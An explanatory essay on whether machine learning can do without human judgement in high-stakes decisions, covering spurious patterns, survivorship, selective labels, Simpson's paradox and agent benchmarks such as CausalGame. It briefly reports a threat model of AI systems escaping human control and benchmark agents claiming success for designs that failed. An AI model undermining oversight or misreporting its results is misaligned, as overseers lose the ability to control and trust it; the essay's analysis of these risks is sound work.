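# Can machine learning be made independent of human judgement in high-stakes decisions?

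## What does it mean to say that AI depends on human experience?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs find patterns in data, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. Banks, hospitals, courts and armies use such programs to make decisions or advise the people who make them. People supply most of the data, choose the goals and check the results. Researchers and critics disagree about how much of this human involvement could ever be removed, especially where a mistake can deprive someone of their life, freedom or home.

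Gary Smith, an economist at Pomona College in California, thinks very little of machine learning can be made independent of human judgement. In *Phantom patterns*, an August 2020 essay on the website IAI News, he argued that computers lack the common sense and wisdom that people gain by living in the real world. A program can calculate how closely the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, moves with the weather in one Australian town, but it does not understand what a temperature or a share price is, or whether the two could be related. As data pile up, Smith concluded, "human wisdom, commonsense, and expertise are needed more than ever." His statistical reason, developed the same year in *Data mining fool's gold*, is that large datasets contain far more coincidental patterns than useful ones.

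Smith had already made a related argument in *AI is dangerous, but not for the reasons you think*, on Oxford University Press' blog. Computers had by then beaten the best human players at chess, Go and the quiz show Jeopardy. Smith objected to the inference that they should therefore make people's important decisions, because finding a chess move has little in common with deciding whether to take a job or buy a house. To illustrate the danger, he invented 1,000 people, half of whom had supposedly suffered heart attacks, and used random numbers for their household spending in 100 categories. By chance, the people without heart attacks had "spent" more on small appliances and household paper products. Smith thinks people contribute the ability to recognize such correlations as meaningless, which a program that only ranks correlations has no basis for doing. The demonstration is narrow, since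 it doesn't test a program with some background knowledge of medicine.

He concluded from this that the danger is that "we think computers are smarter than us" and so let them make decisions they should not make. Smith (2025) was still repeating the line in October 2025, in a piece about the advice that OpenAI's GPT-5 gave on two loans.

This second claim is slightly at odds with the first, because people who fall so easily for a machine's patterns may not have the wisdom to reject them. Smith himself holds that evolution left humans with a craving for patterns, and reputable human researchers produced the findings he mocks, such as the one that a mother's breakfast cereal predicts her baby's sex. His essay therefore supports the view that somebody has to judge whether a pattern is plausible, but it gives much weaker support to the view that people judge this reliably.

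### Language models, agents and reinforcement learning

Most current systems are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network makes a mistake. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and often nobody can work it out by examining the finished network.

A large language model (LLM) is a network of this kind that learns from a very large amount of text to predict the next piece of text. Developers then usually train it further to make it useful for tasks such as answering questions. ChatGPT runs on such models. Smith extends his claim to LLMs. In *Economics Professor Gary Smith Warns About AI Bubble*, he told Pomona College that they cannot tell correlation from causation.

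Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system acts, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned higher rewards. The reward can come from people who rate the outputs or from an automatic check, for example of whether a piece of mathematics is correct. An AI agent pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. It may create files, take actions on the web or delegate work to other agents, with little or no human involvement.

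All of this takes a lot of human labour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review to which over 100 experts contributed, describes the training that follows an LLM's first stage as highly labour-intensive, though artificial data now replace part of the human work.

### One loan model from start to finish

The points at which people are involved are easier to see in a much simpler system than an LLM. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes the stages of a machine-learning project and how the choices at each can lead to harm. Suppose a bank follows those stages to build a model that decides on personal loans.

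Somebody first has to choose the problem, because data alone can't determine which one to solve. A lender could try to predict who will repay, who will earn it the most, or whom its loan officers would have approved. Predicting who will earn it the most may favour customers who pay late fees for years.

Next the bank decides whose records to collect and what to record. If it collects them through a smartphone app, it will get too few from older and poorer people, who are less likely to own a smartphone. Suresh and Guttag point out that data from Boston may mislead if used in Indianapolis, and so may thirty-year-old data if used in Boston today. Lenders' data also has a gap, because the bank knows how its past borrowers behaved but not how the people it refused would have behaved. The judgement of its old loan officers has therefore shaped the data before any modelling starts.

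Each record then needs a label, good borrower or bad. The bank must decide whether one missed payment makes a borrower bad, or three, or only a default, and whatever it picks is a proxy for something it cannot measure directly. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer who trains a hiring model on human ratings of candidates and notices that it seldom picks women. He adds many more women to the data, but nothing changes because the problem is in the ratings. A bank that uses its officers' past approvals as labels risks the same problem. Actual repayments make a better label, at least for the people who got a loan.

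Setting the objective means deciding how much each kind of mistake counts. Suppose a loan earns the bank $1,000 if the borrower repays and costs it $5,000 if not. If *p* is the chance of default, lending is profitable on average when 1,000 × (1 − *p*) is greater than 5,000 × *p*, or when *p* is below one in six, about 17%. If the bank also counts $3,000 for the damage that a default does to the borrower, the limit falls to one in nine, about 11%, and the bank refuses an applicant with a 14% risk whom it would otherwise have accepted. Data can help to estimate *p*, but the $3,000 comes from somebody's view of what a bank owes its customers.

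Once a first version is running, loan officers review its answers and mark the ones they think are wrong, and the developers use those marks in further training. Repayment data also comes in, but each record takes three years to complete, so someone must decide how much weight to give an officer's opinion today relative to the eventual repayment record.

Developers test the model on records held back from its training. They also choose how to measure success, which is easy to get wrong. If 5 borrowers in 100 default, a model that approves everybody is right 95% of the time but useless, because it identifies none of the defaulters. A tester may also ask what the model has learned. Smith's 2020 essay mentions a loan algorithm that treated keeping one's smartphone charged as a sign of creditworthiness, and he dismisses this as rubbish. He may be right, but he reports no test of the rule on new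 borrowers, and people who keep their phones charged could conceivably lead more orderly lives. Deciding whether to keep such a rule requires some knowledge of phones, debt, and what applicants will do once they hear about it.

A manager then decides whether to approve the model for use and what it may do by itself. Applicants can appeal if they are refused. An applicant may write that the bank has confused her with someone of the same name, or that she missed the payments while she was in hospital, which the model had no field for. Someone reads the letter, decides whether to accept her explanation, and can reverse the refusal.

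### Dependence for learning, for validity and for authority

These steps need people for different reasons. A system has a *dependence for learning* when it needs human data, labels or feedback to acquire its abilities, as the loan model needs its labelled records and the officers' marks. It has a *dependence for validity* when it needs people to tell when its learned patterns hold, as the loan model needs the tester who queries the charged phone. It has a *dependence for authority* when it needs a person to authorise its decisions and answer for them, such as the manager who signs off the model or the officer who rules on an appeal.

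The bank could remove most of the model's dependence on human experience for learning. It could lend small sums to randomly chosen applicants, record who pays the money back, and let reinforcement learning adjust the model. Repayments would then replace the officers' labels and marks, though people would still have chosen repayment as the goal. This would not show whether the patterns will last. Applicants might hear that a charged phone helps and start charging their phones, or the town's largest employer might close. The model would keep scoring applicants by the old patterns until borrowers defaulted, after the bank had already made the loans.

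Bengio and colleagues describe a small experiment with the same flaw. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Nothing in training had distinguished reaching the coin from reaching its usual location, and only people who knew the purpose of the task could see that the agent had learned the wrong goal.

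A later model might notice such changes sooner than any loan officer, and so no longer depend on people for validity. The bank or the law may still require a named person to sign, because a customer can question a person and a court can hold one liable. The signature would give the customer somebody who answers for the decision, but it would not improve accuracy.

The reverse can also happen, and it takes much less engineering. However poor its model is, a bank can change a setting tomorrow and let it approve loans without human review. The model then decides alone but still depends on people to identify its mistakes. Smith has this situation in mind. His argument moves from learning to validity to authority: computers have not lived in the world, so they cannot judge whether a pattern is plausible, so nobody should trust them with important decisions. Both steps are open to challenge. A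 model might gain usable knowledge of the world from what people have written about it, or from the results of its own actions. And even if a model judges patterns very well, it might still be wrong to let it decide certain things about people.

### High stakes, and where the person stands

How much this matters depends on the harm an error can do. A high-stakes decision is one whose errors can cause death, loss of liberty, ruin or large-scale harm, and are hard to reverse. A mortgage that could lose a family its house qualifies, but a $500 loan for a sofa hardly does. Minor decisions can also become high-stakes when made in large numbers. A model that wrongly refuses 2% of a million applicants turns away 20,000 people, possibly all for the same bad reason.

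*Human judgement* in high-stakes decisions means a person's assessment of what is true, what matters or what to do in a case that no fixed rule settles. Engineers and lawyers describe where that person stands in relation to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts.

With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. A credit officer who signs every mortgage the model recommends is in the loop. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Human Rights Watch (2013) gives the example of a weapon that selects targets and uses force, supervised by an operator who can stop the attack. With the human *out of* the loop, the system acts and no one can intervene in time, as when a program trades shares within a fraction of a second.

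An organisation chart doesn't reliably show which of these applies. *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 Human Rights Watch report, counted some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision was too limited to make a practical difference. Supervision in offices can be just as limited. An officer who must approve 2,000 loans in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each, which is too little time to review the application.

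### Two opposite fears

Smith fears that people will trust systems that still depend on them. One source of this trust is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Smith worries about loans and hiring, and he told Mind Matters, in *New Book Outlines the Perils of Big (Meaningless) Data*, that handing military operations to algorithms could do even more damage. Across a society, such trust could lead to what Bengio and colleagues call "passive loss of control", in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer control the outcome, even though no system has resisted them.

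The opposite fear is about what happens if the bank's model does outperform its officers. Suppose the bank then stops training officers, and ten years later nobody there can tell whether a strange refusal is a mistake or an insight. The model still makes errors, though fewer than before, and no one can catch them. In the extreme version, "active" loss of control, AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is, with some considering it implausible and others taking even human extinction seriously as an outcome. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions that would allow it: systems able to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. The last condition depends partly on who grants which permissions to which systems.

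Both fears are reasons to keep people involved, but progress in AI would affect them differently. Better systems would ease Smith's worry, because people would have fewer bad patterns to catch with common sense. But they would increase the worry about active loss of control. The ability to plan over long periods and act without help would let a system work without a supervisor, and Bengio and colleagues list it among the abilities that could let a system get around one.

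## Why can data alone not show which patterns to trust?

In *The paradox of big data*, Smith (2020) argued that the more variables a program searches through, the more likely the patterns it finds are to be spurious, meaning that they arose by chance and will not recur. This is a paradox because more data would seem to make useful patterns easier to find. Smith's case that machine learning depends on people for validity starts from this statistical claim.

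Coin tosses show how chance can produce striking patterns in large amounts of data. Ten tosses in a row all land the same way only about once in 500 attempts, so the result looks impressive when it happens. But a streak of at least ten turns up 62% of the time in 1,000 tosses, and is practically certain in 10,000. Smith borrows a joke from the physicist Richard Feynman, who told an audience that he had just seen a car with the licence plate ARW 357 and asked them to imagine the odds. Any particular plate is very unlikely, but he was bound to see some plate. A program that searches a database and reports the most striking pattern does much the same thing, because it was likely to find some striking pattern by chance.

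To measure the effect, Smith generated random data. In each run he created a set of candidate variables and let only five of them, plus some noise, determine an outcome. He then used half the observations to build a prediction model by stepwise regression, which adds the variable with the strongest statistical link to the outcome, then the next strongest, and stops when no remaining variable has a p-value below 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a link at least that strong if only chance were at work.) He tested the model on the other half. Smith did this 100,000 times for each combination of numbers of candidates and observations.

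| Candidate variables | Irrelevant share of the variables chosen | Correlation in the data used to build the model | Correlation in new data | Correlation in new data, after building on 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 0.657 | 0.606 | 0.645 |
| 100 | 59.9% | 0.780 | 0.478 | 0.632 |
| 500 | 96.2% | 1.000 | 0.266 | 0.577 |
| 1,000 | 96.9% | 1.000 | 0.245 | 0.503 |

The correlations compare predicted with actual outcomes, with 1 being a perfect match. Except in the last column, the program built its models from 100 observations. With 1,000 candidate variables, it fitted those observations perfectly but predicted new ones badly. Irrelevant variables also displaced real ones. With 100 candidates, the model lacked at least one of the five real variables in 50.2% of the runs, and later testing could not restore it. When Smith gave the program 100 random variables and no real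 ones, it still selected between six and seven on average. The average correlation was 0.549 in the data used to build the model and zero in new data.

The last column supports Smith's thesis less well. With ten times as many observations and 100 candidates, the model predicted almost as well as if the program had considered only the five real variables, even though about half the variables it chose were still irrelevant. The paradox comes from adding more facts about each person, not from adding more people. Smith also blames data mining in general, but he tested only stepwise regression, a fairly crude method. He didn't run the same simulation with the gentler methods he mentions, such as ridge regression, which shrinks every estimated effect towards zero.

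If the number of real predictors is fixed, testing more candidates lowers the share of findings that are true. Suppose there are 10 real predictors, and a test detects a real one 80% of the time (its power) and wrongly passes an irrelevant one 5% of the time (its significance level). Among 1,000 candidates, about 8 real predictors and 50 false ones pass, so 14% of the findings are true. Among 100,000 candidates, about 8 real predictors and 5,000 false ones pass, so only 0.16% are true.

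This assumes that the number of real predictors stays at ten as the number of candidates grows. Smith makes the same assumption in his general argument, supposing "a relatively fixed number of useful patterns" in Mind Matters' *Ransacking Flawed Data For Hidden Treasures Seldom Ends Well* (2020). If every new batch of variables contained real predictors in the same proportion as before, the true share would stay at 14%. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on the variables added, since blood pressure is more likely to predict heart attacks than a fondness for apples is.

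### The "debt" trading rule

Smith's best real example comes from the stock market. Preis, Moat and Stanley (2013), in *Quantifying Trading Behavior in Financial Markets Using Google Trends*, looked for early warnings of market moves in Google search volumes. Each week they compared the searches for a word with the average of the preceding weeks. Their rule was to buy the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, if searches had fallen and to sell it if they had risen. The rule did best with the word "debt" and a three-week average, earning 23.0% a year from January 2004 to February 2011, against 2.2% for buying and holding the index. According to slides by Preis, the total gain was 326%, against 16%.

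Smith counted 588 strategies that the researchers had tried (98 words with six averaging periods each), or 1,176 if they also tried each rule in reverse. He then applied the "debt" rule to the following years, up to the end of 2018. It earned 2.81% a year, while buying and holding earned 8.60%. Over the whole period, a $10,000 investment would have gained roughly $2,400 under the rule and $9,100 from buying and holding.

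A rule can also fail because traders read about it and act on it, so the later returns don't prove that the original pattern was a fluke. A separate check makes a fluke more likely. *Predicting financial markets with Google Trends and not so random keywords* (2013) compared finance words with words for illnesses, classic cars and arcade games, and the finance words predicted the market no better. (Some other keywords did work, so search data may not be worthless.)

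The example supports Smith's statistical argument better than it supports his remedy. "Debt" is a sensible word to connect with falling share prices. Preis and colleagues had deliberately included finance terms, and an experienced investor asked to strike out the silly ones would probably have kept "debt". Someone discovered the rule's weakness by testing it on new data.

Searching data without a theory can still find patterns that last. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) compared about 200 predictors published in peer-reviewed journals with predictors mined from company accounts. A program built about 29,000 accounting ratios, with no theory about which should matter, and kept those that had predicted share returns with a t-statistic above 2.0, roughly the usual 5% threshold. After the original study periods ended, the published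 predictors kept 53% of their returns on average and the mined ones kept 51%. Predictors that economists had explained as a reward for risk did no better than the mined ones, and if anything did worse. Using only data up to 1980, the program also identified themes, such as share issuance and inventory growth, that finance journals published decades later.

Smith could answer that accountants had already done the hard part by deciding what was worth recording about a company. The program used some 240 accounting items, and none of them was the temperature in an Australian town. That reply seems fair, but it gives people a smaller role than Smith does. Their knowledge may have determined which facts were collected, while their explanations of the patterns added almost nothing. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to finance research published between 1973 and 2016, and the returns from the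 mined patterns shrank considerably after 2004.

### Catching chance patterns without wisdom

Software can also adjust for the number of patterns it has tried. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so for 1,000 tests a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.00005. If none of the 1,000 patterns is real, about 50 would pass without the correction, but with it the chance that any pass is just under 5%.

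The strict threshold also rejects real patterns. In the example with 10 real predictors, each would now have about a 10% chance of passing instead of 80%, so perhaps one would pass. For a standard test, about three times as many observations would restore the 80% chance. With 100,000 candidates, the threshold falls to 0.0000005, and keeping the 80% chance takes a little over four times the original observations. A hundredfold increase in candidates therefore requires less than 50% more observations. Where records are plentiful, this largely resolves the paradox. Stock markets are a harder case, because nobody can collect another sample of the years 2004 to 2011.

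Smith cites a 2018 paper on bitcoin that estimated 810 relationships between the currency's returns and other variables. It reported that 63 were significant at the 10% level, fewer than the roughly 81 that random numbers would have produced.

Dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests is too strict when the tests overlap heavily, as 588 versions of one trading rule do. *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap* (Sullivan, Timmermann and White, 1998) handles this overlap with the bootstrap, which resamples the historical record many times to estimate how well the best of many rules would do by luck.

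Testing on held-out data is another defence, though Smith thinks it a weak one. An early version of his paper, *The Paradox of Big Data* (Smith, 2019), reports 10,000 simulations in which a program chose the best of 100 random predictors on 100 observations and then tested it on 100 more. The useless predictor passed the second test at the 5% level in 530 simulations, and at the 1% level in 101. Smith rightly concludes that such a test guarantees nothing, but it also rejected about 95% of the flukes without using any information about what the variables meant.

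His better objection is that if a pattern fails on the held-out data, the program can look for others until one passes both times, which makes the held-out data part of the search. Among random correlations, 1 in 20 passes on the first half of the data and 1 in 400 passes on both halves, so a program that tries 100,000 of them will find about 250 that pass on both.

The solution is to use the final test data only once. Researchers can pre-register a test by publishing the exact hypothesis and method before they see the results. If someone had registered the "debt" rule in February 2011 and waited, the following years would have been a fair test of it, without anyone needing an opinion about why people search for "debt". A program can follow the same procedure. It can also log every pattern it has tried, which researchers are not always willing to do.

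### When the pattern is really there

All these checks deal with chance, which averages out as observations accumulate. Patterns caused by a fault in the data are harder to get rid of. They are really there, and they pass every test on held-out data because the held-out data has the same fault.

The best-known case comes from the Second World War, when the statistician Abraham Wald worked on how to judge bombers' vulnerability from the damage on those that returned. In the usual telling, officers wanted to add armour where they saw the most bullet holes, and Wald told them to put it where they saw the fewest. Suppose 400 planes each take one hit, 200 in the engine and 200 in the fuselage. If 120 of the planes with engine hits and 20 of those with fuselage hits crash, the ground crew will count 80 engine holes and 180 fuselage holes. The proportions would still be misleading if the crew inspected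 a million returning planes. Wald needed to know, or assume, where the enemy's bullets hit planes in general, and he could not learn that from the returning planes alone.

This trap is called *survivorship*, and it occurs when the data contains only the cases that came through some process. Surveys have a milder version of it, because only certain people answer. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys in India in 2021 with official records of first COVID-19 vaccinations. The larger survey, with about 25,000 responses at a time, overstated the rate by 37% on average. The smaller one, with about 2,700 responses from a designed sample, was off by 14%. The larger survey also had the narrower margin of error, which made its less accurate estimate look more reliable.

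In high-stakes decisions, an earlier decision often determines which outcomes get recorded, a problem known as *selective labels*. The bank had no repayment records for applicants it refused, and a court can't observe whether defendants it jailed before trial would have absconded. Suppose judges release teenagers only when a parent comes to the hearing, but the files don't record who came. Few of the released teenagers abscond, so a model trained on the files rates teenagers as safe. It then recommends release even for teenagers whose parents didn't come, though it has no evidence about how they behave when released. More files from the same judges wouldn't supply that evidence, because those judges don't release such teenagers.

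*Data leakage* means that a model has information in training or testing that it won't have when it makes real decisions. Suppose a bank's loan records include the number of calls from its debt-collection department. That number predicts default very well because the department calls people who have stopped paying, but for a new applicant it is always zero. The records held out for testing also include the calls, so the model looks almost perfect until the bank starts using it. Software can catch some leaks by comparing the date of each entry with the date of the decision. If the dates are missing, catching this leak requires knowing something about what a collections department does.

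### Kidney stones and Simpson's paradox

Data can also mislead when no cases are missing. *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) gives the results of a 1980s comparison between open surgery for kidney stones and percutaneous nephrolithotomy, in which the surgeon removes the stone through a small puncture.

| Successful treatments | Open surgery | Puncture |
|---|---|---|
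| Stones under 2 cm | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) |
| Stones of 2 cm or more | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) |

Open surgery did better for both small and large stones, yet the puncture did better overall. This kind of reversal between the groups and the total is called Simpson's paradox. It happened here because doctors mostly used the puncture for small stones, which are easier to treat, and open surgery for large ones. Stone size is a *confounder*, a factor that influences both the treatment a patient gets and the result.

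An analyst who knows this can correct for it. *Causal Confirmation Measures* recalculates the success rates as if both treatments had been given to the same mix of patients, using the proportions among all 700, of whom 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones. Open surgery would then succeed in 0.51 × 93.1 + 0.49 × 73.0, or about 83% of cases, and the puncture in 0.51 × 86.7 + 0.49 × 68.8, or about 78%, which reverses the original ranking. A larger sample would not have corrected the ranking, because even seven million patients treated in the original proportions would produce the same misleading totals.

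Always splitting the data into groups can give the wrong answer, as Bonovas and Piovani's second example shows. In eight Dutch hospitals, 3.3% of patients who received preventive antibiotics developed a urinary infection, compared with 4.6% of the others. But when researchers divided the hospitals into those with low and high infection rates, patients on antibiotics did worse in both groups (1.8% against 0.7% in the low-rate hospitals, and 13.3% against 6.5% in the high-rate ones). Bonovas and Piovani treat the hospital as a confounder, like stone size. The researchers divided the hospitals by infection rate, however, which the antibiotics may have helped to lower. The low-rate hospitals gave antibiotics to 60.7% of patients, and the others to only 9.8%. If the drugs were part of the reason for the difference in infection rates, splitting the hospitals this way could hide their benefit. The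 arithmetic has the same form as in the kidney-stone study, so it can't show whether to trust the combined or the divided results.

### The pneumonia patients with asthma

In the 1990s, a model affected by a confounder of this sort was nearly used on patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues) describes a project that used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest at home. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, when comparing a patient who had died with one who had survived, the network gave the higher risk to the patient who had died 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method.

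The researchers had also trained a less accurate system that produced rules people could read. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying. These patients did die less often than average. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia dangerous, so they usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment more than offset the added risk. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that lowered these patients' risk.

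Testing on held-out patients would not have exposed the misleading rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, because the held-out patients with asthma had also gone to intensive care. People noticed the problem because they could read the rule and it contradicted what they knew about asthma. They assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern, and they could have corrected that. They were worried about what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received prompt care, the network might advise sending them home. The project therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients.

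Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to train a newer kind of readable model, which shows in a graph how each feature changes the risk. It was slightly more accurate than the other methods they compared it with. It found the asthma pattern again and also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk, probably for similar reasons. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a talk at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the researchers believe the old neural network had also learned such patterns about chest pain and heart disease, and that nobody knew it at the time.

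The case only partly supports human judgement, because people caught the pattern that a readable model showed them but missed others of the same kind for about twenty years. The case also shows that whether a pattern is a mistake depends on what it is used for. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describes the unrepaired model as good for a health insurer, which only wants to predict who will die under the usual care. The model needs repair before a doctor uses it to choose the care.

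The same records illustrate *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those it meets in use. The model rated patients as safer if they had no result for blood urea nitrogen, a test that can point to kidney damage. Apparently doctors didn't order it for people who looked healthy. If a hospital started testing everyone on arrival, that clue would disappear, even though the patients' health hadn't changed. Software could detect that the blank entries had gone, but someone would have to know why they were blank to predict that the change would make the risk scores less reliable.

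### Same records, different effects

The charged smartphones in Smith's loan example illustrate a general reason why observations alone cannot show which patterns to trust. Suppose half of a bank's borrowers keep their phones charged. Of these, 96% repay their loans, compared with 88% of the others. Here are two possible explanations for this difference.

- **Charging helps.** Borrowers with a working phone see the bank's payment reminders. The two groups are otherwise alike.
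- **Charging does nothing.** Half the borrowers are orderly people, who charge their phones and repay 96% of the time. The rest let their phones run down and repay 88% of the time.

Both accounts produce the same records in the same proportions, so no number of records can show which is correct. Suppose the bank now gives every borrower a spare battery, and all the phones stay charged. If charging helps, 96% of borrowers will repay. If it does nothing, the figure will stay at 92%, the average of the two groups. A bank that only wants to forecast repayments can ignore the difference as long as nobody changes their habits, but a bank deciding whether to buy the batteries needs to know which account is correct.

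Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, arranges such questions in a hierarchy of three levels. The lowest level is about what to expect after *seeing* something, such as a charged phone. The middle level is about what happens if somebody *does* something, such as handing out batteries. The highest is about what *would have happened* in a particular case if somebody had acted differently. A theorem about the hierarchy shows that, apart from rare special cases, information from one level is not enough to answer the questions on the level above.

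This limits experiments as well. Suppose the bank gives batteries to randomly chosen borrowers and finds that charging raises repayment from 88 to 96 in every 100. The batteries may have prevented 8 defaults and caused none, or prevented 12 and caused 4 among borrowers who stayed up shopping online. Both would give the same totals, so the bank couldn't use the experiment to determine whether a battery would have prevented a particular borrower's default.

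The theorem applies to data without assumptions, and people routinely avoid its limits by adding assumptions. For example, the corrected kidney-stone figures give the effect of the treatments only if stone size was the only important difference between the patients. The table can't establish that, but a surgeon might know that it was true, or that it was false because frail patients tended to get the puncture.

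### Where the missing knowledge could come from

Only knowledge of how the records arose, or an experiment, can supply what they lack. Smith's own model of good practice is an experiment. Doctors knew that blood clots can trigger heart attacks and that aspirin inhibits clotting, so in the 1980s researchers randomly assigned 22,000 doctors to take either aspirin or a placebo. The placebo group had more than three times as many fatal heart attacks. Random assignment cuts the link between the treatment and everything else about the person, including factors nobody has thought of.

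Humans may not have to supply any of this. The fact that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous is in medical textbooks, and an LLM trained on them might raise the same objection the doctors did, though whether current models do so reliably needs testing. A program can also assign treatments at random, so it might learn from its own experiments. Smith allows for this possibility. He writes that currently "only human expertise can" tell true variables from irrelevant ones, and he expects the problem to last until computers acquire the common sense and expertise to do it.

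However, experiments are hardest to run where the stakes are highest. Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to get cleaner data. No hospital would send half its asthmatic pneumonia patients home to see how many died, whether a person or a machine proposed the trial.

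## Can current AI systems notice data traps without a human?

Smith gives a reason to doubt that an LLM could judge the asthma rule as the doctors did, however many medical textbooks it had learned from. In *The Core Problem with Large Language Models* (Mind Matters, January 2026), he argued that LLMs mine words much as older algorithms mined numbers. A conventional data-mining program makes no use of what its column names mean, so it would find the same correlations if the names were random characters. According to Smith, an LLM likewise picks up patterns among words but not how the words relate to the world, so it cannot tell true statements from false ones.

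Smith doesn't expect larger models to solve this, because more text and computing power still wouldn't connect them to the world. Training by experts helps with the questions they foresaw, but they can't foresee them all. Many real decisions also depend on subjective probabilities, such as how likely a new restaurant is to survive, which Smith thinks no trainer can supply in advance.

Smith's evidence is mostly a collection of mishaps. An airline's chatbot misstated the policy on bereavement fares, lawyers filed a document citing cases that didn't exist, and a car dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a $76,000 car for a dollar. The hundreds of examples he has published prove that LLMs make absurd mistakes, but they can't show how often. Like the records of Wald's returning bombers, the collection contains only some of the cases, because columnists seldom hear about uneventful answers.

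In *LLMs Can't Be Trusted for Financial Advice*, Smith (2024) also put 11 questions about financial decisions to three prominent LLMs. Their answers sounded authoritative but were full of mistakes in arithmetic and reasoning. These results are now out of date. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in the month the article appeared, came last in an October 2026 comparison of 17 models.

An AI system can name a data trap, notice it or act on it. Suppose a bank gives an LLM its loan records, which don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid. The LLM *names* the trap if it explains the problem correctly when asked whether this gap could bias a model. Good recall of a statistics textbook could be enough for that. It *notices* the trap if it raises the problem when the bank has only asked for a model. It *acts* if it does something that works, such as lending small sums at random and using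 the results properly. A system that decides alone needs to notice and act, because nobody will be there to ask about the trap.

*Ice cream doesn't cause drowning* (Du and colleagues, May 2025) is an early benchmark in this area. Girshovitz, Zeltzer and Gilad-Bachrach (2026) cite it in *Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* as evidence that LLMs can fail to notice Simpson's paradox and selection bias even when their code runs without errors. Two benchmarks from 2026 also require AI agents to collect evidence and act on it.

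### The drones that came back

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) turns a problem like Wald's into a game. An AI agent designs a drone by deciding how much armour to put on its engine, wings, antenna and other parts. The agent usually starts with records of earlier flights, but only of drones that survived. It can then fly up to 200 drones in at most ten batches before submitting a final design, which the simulator flies 1,000 times. In most of the 14 scenarios, the agent wins if its design survives at least 75% of those flights. The best possible designs survive between 78% and 85%.

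In the antenna scenarios, a working antenna sends out signals that enemies can detect. An undamaged one adds 75 percentage points to the chance of detection, while a drone that has lost its antenna faces only 30% of the basic risk. The best design therefore gives the antenna no armour, so that storms destroy it early. Many of the surviving drones have broken antennas, which might wrongly suggest that antennas need more armour. In another group of scenarios, drones that fly low are more likely to crash because electromagnetic interference is stronger in the low-altitude zones. The initial records don't show this interference, and the pattern of crashes wrongly suggests fitting a better engine.

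The survival rate measures how the agents acted. The researchers also had three LLMs grade each agent's written explanation, which comes closer to measuring whether the agent noticed the trap. The agents had some help, because their instructions warned them that some environmental data was hidden and suggested asking whether more armour always improves survival.

The researchers tested 30 models, running each three times on every scenario. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average survival rate at 68.0%, followed by GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 at high effort, both at 67.8%. Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were last at about 50%, slightly worse than random designs (52%). More reasoning effort didn't reliably help, as GPT-5.5 scored 66.8% at its normal setting and 65.4% at its highest.

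CausalGame concludes that no model shows reliable causal thinking, but its averages understate how well the better models coped with missing drones. In the five antenna scenarios with survivor-only records, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 79% and high-effort GPT-5.5 averaged 80%, both above the winning threshold and close to the optimum of about 82%. Two other scenarios pull down every model's average because conditions change between the trial flights and the final one. In one of them all 30 models scored between 30% and 35%, and in the other none exceeded 33%. An agent can't learn the final flight's weather from the trial flights, and a human engineer would also have needed a forecast. Without these two scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 would have averaged about 74%.

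Agents still did worse when the records covered only surviving drones, averaging 63.8% across all models, compared with 72.5% with a balanced sample. Their explanations were much worse than their designs. On each of the three criteria for causal reasoning, between 87% and 92% of sessions scored zero, including many that won. The setup may partly explain this, since the published instructions told agents to maximise survival and didn't list what the graders would look for. But identifying the mechanism went with better results. Among agents whose trial designs had achieved 75% to 85% survival, those that had identified it did 3 points better on the final flight than in the trials, while the others did 4.5 points worse.

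The most common failure was too little exploration. In 74% of the antenna sessions, the agent tried no more than two settings for at least one part. In about 10%, it found that a lightly armoured antenna worked and then submitted a more heavily armoured one. One Claude Opus 4.5 agent got 70% survival with an antenna armour of 5 but chose 10 for its final design. In 39 sessions, agents claimed success for designs that fell well short. For example, before seeing its result, GLM-4.7 reported that it expected to beat the 75% threshold, but the result was 50.1%. A system that decides alone can't rely on such reports when deciding whether to stop.

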